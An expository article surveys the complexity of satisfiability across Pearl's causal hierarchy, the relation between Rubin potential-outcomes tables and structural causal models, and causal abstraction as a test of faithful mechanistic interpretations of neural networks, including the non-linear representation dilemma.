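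*The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (van der Zander and colleagues, 2023) showed that the problem becomes harder for the languages of association and intervention with multiplication, which are both complete for the class succ-∃ℝ. A typical problem in this class is the same as for ∃ℝ, except that the system of equations is given in compressed form and may be exponentially longer than that description. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (Ibeling, Icard and Mossé, 2024) extended the result to counterfactuals, so the three levels are again equally hard.

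Without multiplication, they are not. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) collects the known results, which the table lists by language.

| Arithmetic | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no summation sign | NP | NP | NP |
| Multiplication, no summation sign | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Addition and summation sign | NP^PP | PSPACE | NEXP |
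| Multiplication and summation sign | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ | succ-∃ℝ |

NP^PP is NP with access to a subroutine that counts solutions, and NEXP is like NP but allows exponential instead of polynomial time. In the third row, each class contains the one to its left, and researchers generally expect them to be different. The answer to Mossé, Ibeling and Icard's question therefore depends on the notation. Causal reasoning is no harder than probabilistic reasoning in the languages they studied, but it appears to be harder in a language with summation signs and no multiplication.

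Another extension makes the problem undecidable. Researchers often write equations such as P(x and y) = P(x) × P(y) and mean them to hold for all values x of X and y of Y, without saying how many values there are. Ibeling and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every question in a language that allows such general statements and does not limit how many values a variable can have. Their argument uses Li's 2023 theorem that no algorithm can always determine whether some conditional independence statements imply another when the variables may have any finite number of values. The argument does not use the summation sign.

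For any fixed number of values per variable, an algorithm can decide whether a counterexample exists. A program could therefore try two values, then three, and so on. It would eventually find a counterexample if one existed, but would otherwise run forever. Ibeling and colleagues point out that the language that leaves the number of values unrestricted is the natural one for stating the general rules of the do-calculus.

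### What a known causal graph changes

Bläser and colleagues prove that assuming a particular causal graph never makes the problem easier in the worst case, even though it can rule out many models. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables rules out almost nothing, so the version of the problem with a graph includes the version without one.

Sometimes a graph makes the problem harder. The associational language with only addition becomes at least as hard as ∃ℝ, even without the summation sign, because missing arrows can force variables to be independent, which brings in multiplication. With summation signs and only addition, the interventional language goes from PSPACE-complete to NEXP-complete. The counterfactual language with summation signs gets no harder, because its formulas can already describe the graph by requiring that a variable keep its value whenever its parents keep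 theirs, whatever happens to the other variables.

### What worst-case results mean for software

All of these results are about the hardest formulas of a given length, so completeness for NP or ∃ℝ does not show that a typical causal question takes a long time to answer. The formulas that researchers write may be much easier. Boolean satisfiability is also NP-complete, but solvers such as CVC4, which handle it as part of a larger problem, are still useful.

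In *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025) looked for features that make formulas easier to check for satisfiability. They found an algorithm for counterfactual formulas with only addition whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the formula when the number of variables and the number of values per variable are fixed. It tries every causal order and solves a system of linear inequalities for each. The system has one unknown for each possible combination of functions, so there are 128 for three two-valued variables, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. The algorithm can handle a long list of claims about very few variables, but it is impractical for large models.

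They also found a case in which causal formulas are harder than probabilistic ones. If a formula has only addition, its variables have few values, and the variables that appear together form a tree-like pattern, an efficient algorithm exists for probabilities alone. With interventions, the problem is NP-complete even if each variable appears together with at most one other. Suppose a formula requires that V be 0 under do(W=1) and that W be 0 under do(V=1). An intervention can't affect earlier variables, so whichever variable comes first in the causal order must always be 0. Each such pair gives a yes-or-no choice, and further inequalities can link these choices to express any Boolean satisfiability problem. Mossé and colleagues' translation guesses the order, but a real program would have to search for it.

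The translation therefore does not turn a fast probability solver into a fast causal one. A general causal solver will sometimes run for a very long time unless its developer limits the formulas it accepts or settles for approximate answers. If the ranges of the variables are unlimited, no amount of time is enough to guarantee an answer.

Many useful tasks don't require a general solver. For example, a program can check in time proportional to the size of a graph whether the graph implies that two sets of variables are independent given a third. Mossé and colleagues also note that deduction is the last stage of an inference. Before that, someone has to find reasonable assumptions and express them in a formal language, and a faster solver would not make those assumptions more likely to be true.

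## Causal abstraction in statistics and in neural networks

Statisticians and economists often use the potential outcomes framework, or Rubin causal model, to state causal assumptions without writing down any functions. A unit can be a patient, a school or a firm. Y_x(u) is the value Y would have for unit u if X were set to x, so the effect of a treatment on one patient is Y_1(u) − Y_0(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers usually estimate average effects.

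A Rubin model is essentially a table with a row for each unit, a column for each potential outcome and a probability for each row. A structural causal model also determines such a table, but a Rubin model does not require functions that generate the entries.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Pearl has long held that the two frameworks are logically equivalent, so that a theorem in one is a theorem in the other. Others prefer potential outcomes because they think structural models add unnecessary assumptions. Wang and colleagues describe the frameworks as differing in both assumptions and language.

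### When a structural model can produce a Rubin table

In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) turned part of this dispute into a mathematical question and answered it. In any table, a variable that an intervention sets to a value must have that value. A structural model can produce the table only if two more conditions hold.

The first is composition, the condition from Ibeling and Icard's 2019 paper that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. In symbols, if Z_w(u) = z, then Y_{w,z}(u) = Y_w(u), where w stands for any other interventions.

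The other condition, reversibility, concerns feedback. If setting Z to z would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make Z equal z, then Y must equal y without either intervention. Suppose each of two shops would open if the other were made to open, and close if the other were made to close. Reversibility then implies that the first shop is both open and closed when nobody intervenes, so no table with these entries can satisfy the condition.

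When a complete table meets both conditions, one can read the functions from it, much as Ibeling and Icard had recovered equations from programs. A table that lists only some potential outcomes is representable if one can fill in the rest without violating either condition.

### Why every Rubin model is an abstraction

Suppose a patient takes a half-strength aspirin for a headache and it does nothing, but the full-strength tablet a doctor would give would have cured the headache. A table that records only "aspirin" or "no aspirin" violates composition, because making the patient take aspirin changes the outcome even though the patient was already taking it.

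| | Dose | Aspirin | Headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Half | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor gives aspirin | Full | Yes | No |

The violation disappears if the model has a variable for the dose. Setting the dose to "half" leaves the headache as it was, while setting it to "full" changes the dose. The coarse table still correctly predicts what happens when the doctor gives aspirin, provided that "give aspirin" always means the full dose. The table is then a causal abstraction of the detailed model, which is a simpler causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed one.

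Ibeling and Icard proved that every Rubin model, including those that violate composition or reversibility, is an abstraction of a representable one. Users of potential outcomes can therefore keep tables that violate these conditions, and users of structural models can treat a violation as a sign that the variables are too coarse. But a suitable detailed model always exists mathematically, so researchers can't infer from its existence whether the missing detail is a dose, a time of day or something else.

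### A structural assumption in clinical trials

Composition also plays an unstated part in a standard method for trials in which some patients ignore their assignment. Suppose a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or to a control group. In the drug group 70% take the drug and 62% recover, while in the control group 10% take it anyway and 50% recover. The method, which the economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist published in 1994, estimates the drug's average effect on the "compliers", the patients who would take it only if assigned to it. With Z for assignment, X for taking the drug and Y for recovery, the formula is

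(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0]) = (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.20.

The drug therefore raises the compliers' recovery rate by 20 percentage points. The usual assumptions are that assignment is random and affects recovery only through the drug, and that nobody would take the drug only when assigned not to take it.

The calculation attributes the whole 12-point difference to the compliers, so assignment must make no difference to a patient who would take the drug either way. The assumption that assignment works only through the drug doesn't quite imply this, because it concerns outcomes when an intervention fixes both assignment and drug-taking, whereas the trial fixes only assignment and lets patients decide whether to take the drug. The argument also needs composition, the principle that making a patient take the drug changes nothing if they would have taken it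 anyway.

Without composition, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the 10% who always take the drug get full-strength tablets in the drug group and all recover, but in the control group they have to buy useless half-strength tablets and none recover. They account for 10 of the 12 points. The compliers account for the other 2, so the drug's effect on them is about 3 points (0.02 / 0.60), not the estimated 20. Careful statisticians exclude such cases by assuming that the treatment has no hidden versions, an assumption that plays much the same role as composition.

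Ibeling and Icard also worked in the opposite direction and characterized the equations between potential outcomes that a causal graph implies.

### From statistics to neural networks

A trained neural network is a structural causal model whose functions are all known. Researchers can set any unit to any value and rerun the network exactly, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. But the complete list of functions is far too long to understand. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network's behavior by the computations inside it, usually with a much simpler algorithm. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether the algorithm matches the network or only sounds plausible.

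In *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), Geiger, Potts and Icard proposed causal abstraction as the test of whether an interpretation of a model is faithful. Ibeling was one of eight authors who joined after this preprint and before the final article was published.

The published article includes an algebra of interventions that is not among the five contributions listed in the preprint. The algebra resembles Ibeling's earlier work in logic, but the article does not attribute it to Ibeling. The acknowledgments list feedback from the reviewers and Nora Belrose and a grant from Open Philanthropy, but not who contributed what. Ibeling has made no known individual public statement about interpretability or AI safety, so the article's claims are best credited to all eleven authors.

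### When an algorithm matches a network

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher first proposes an alignment. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units in the network, ignores any units left over, and translates the activity of each group into a value of the variable. Some interventions on the network then correspond to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention i,

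τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_{ω(i)}).

L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result (the left side) must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it (the right side).

Suppose a network computes a + b + c, and the hypothesis is that the hidden unit h holds a + b. The network outputs 6 on the input (1, 2, 3). The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), records the value of h, and then runs it on (1, 2, 3) again with h fixed at the recorded value. If the hypothesis is right, h is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the output must be 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis.

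An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because h could hold a different pair of numbers. The table shows the outputs for several possibilities, assuming the rest of the network supplies whatever h does not hold.

| What h holds | h copied from (4, 5, 6) | h copied from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| b + c | 11 + 1 = 12 | 15 + 1 = 16 |
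| a | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

All three pairs pass the first test because every number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). The second test distinguishes the pairs, so researchers run many swaps.

Geiger and colleagues use a slightly richer task. The network takes two pairs of shapes as input and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 81³ (more than half a million) ways to run the network on one input while copying the result for each pair from two others. The researchers built a small network by hand to implement the algorithm, and used a program to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree in all of these cases. For a network trained on the same task, they could not tell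 from the weights whether it uses this algorithm, but they found a match by applying a learned rotation to its hidden activity.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the article also defines approximate abstraction. A researcher chooses how to score the similarity of two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarize the scores. One common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

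In the addition example, suppose h actually holds b + c. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the hypothesis that h holds a + b predicts the right output only when c − a is the same in both runs, as with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). That happens 6.7% of the time, so repeated swaps would quickly expose the error.

An explanation with an average accuracy of 99% can still be wrong on every input of some rare type. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for only some inputs. Their definition lets a researcher test only those inputs or report the worst score, but does not require either.

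### Changing part of what a unit holds

The swaps so far replace a unit's mechanism with a constant, which fails when no unit holds the quantity of interest by itself. Let s = a + b, and suppose a network has two hidden units, m = 2s − c and n = 2c − s, and outputs m + n, which equals s + c. The network computes a + b, but each unit mixes it with c.

| | m | n | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
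| Run on (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| First run with m copied | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| First run with n copied | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First run with s replaced by 9 | 15 | −3 | 12 |

Copying m, n or both never gives 12. To change s alone, the researcher has to recover s and c from the two units, replace s with 9, keep c at 3 and convert these back to m and n. The new values of m and n depend on the c that the network computed from the current input, so the intervention does not set the units to constants.

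To cover such cases, Geiger and colleagues generalize interventions from replacing a mechanism to transforming it. A transformation takes the old mechanism as input and returns a new one. Some transformations do not isolate any part of the network, so Geiger and colleagues require a set of transformations to behave like ordinary interventions in two respects: the order of changes to different features doesn't matter, and a later change to a feature overrides an earlier one. Replacing s with 9 meets these requirements, but reversing a unit's yes-or-no output does not, because doing it twice restores the original output.

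### Activation patching and sparse autoencoders

The article aims partly to describe existing interpretability methods in one vocabulary so that researchers can compare them. In activation patching, a researcher copies activity from one run into another, as in the addition example. Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patching" as a synonym for "interchange intervention", although some researchers also use it for setting activity to zero or adding to it.

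Sparse autoencoders address the problem of mixed units. An encoder turns the activity of a layer into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and a decoder turns the features back into activity. Training penalizes reconstruction error and the total size of the features. If the reconstruction were perfect, the encoder and decoder would serve as the conversion between (m, n) and (s, c), and a researcher could change one feature and decode the result. In practice the reconstruction always has some error, so the features describe the network only approximately. The autoencoder also doesn't label its features, so someone has to propose what each one represents and then test it with interventions.

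Under the framework, researchers can also influence a network without learning how it reasons. In activation steering, they push a network's activity in some direction to change what it writes. According to Geiger and colleagues, this can work even on activity that is identical for every normal input. Swapping such activity between runs would change nothing, so the activity plays no part in how the network usually tells inputs apart.

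### The objection that any network matches any algorithm

The conversion between (m, n) and (s, c) is linear, since it only multiplies and adds. Many researchers assume that networks store concepts linearly, but Geiger and colleagues considered this assumption too restrictive to build into the theory. They allowed any invertible conversion and argued that experiments can show whether a particular one is useful.

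In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this freedom makes the test trivial. If the conversion can be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, chiefly that different inputs produce different hidden activity and that some hidden activity can produce each output. Roughly, the conversion can determine the input from the hidden activity, compute a + b itself and treat the sum as a feature of the network, so that the network appears to add. When a researcher changes that feature, the conversion maps the new value to hidden activity that produces the required output.

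Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom ate, Tom gave a coin to", where the answer is "Ann". With non-linear conversions, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so a perfect score can't mean that they contain the algorithm. The same method matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task.

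Restricting the conversion to linear functions removes the problem but misses any concept that a network stores in a non-linear way, and there is evidence that some networks do this. One compromise is to report how complex a conversion has to be. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler conversions were enough as training progressed, which suggests that complexity indicates something about what a network has learned. However, they see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

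The result undermines the idea that experiments alone can justify a conversion. If every algorithm can pass the test under some conversion, passing is evidence only when the researcher has limited the conversions in advance. The result does not invalidate the mathematical definition of abstraction or the matches that researchers found with linear conversions.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that, under a loose enough mapping, even a rock implements every simple computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Icard, cites Sutter and colleagues' paper and the literature on such triviality arguments. It uses causal abstraction to explain what it takes to implement a computation, and connects the question to generalization and prediction. Ibeling is not an author. *Causal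 and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) continues research on the theory and cites this essay and the 2025 article.

Someone who emphasizes prediction might fit the conversion on some inputs and test it on others. This would detect a conversion that had only memorized its training examples. But the theorem guarantees a conversion that works on every input, which would pass this test, so some limit on complexity is still necessary.

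A LessWrong post on a small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability gives another reason why the range of inputs matters. In its example, a detailed model has two inputs that are always equal, and a simpler model predicts it correctly both when they are 0 and when they are 1. Definitions like Geiger and colleagues' therefore accept the simpler model as an abstraction, although it would be wrong if the inputs ever differed. The post rejects the defence that the abstraction is valid for the inputs that occur, because the point of understanding an algorithm is partly to predict what it will do in new cases.
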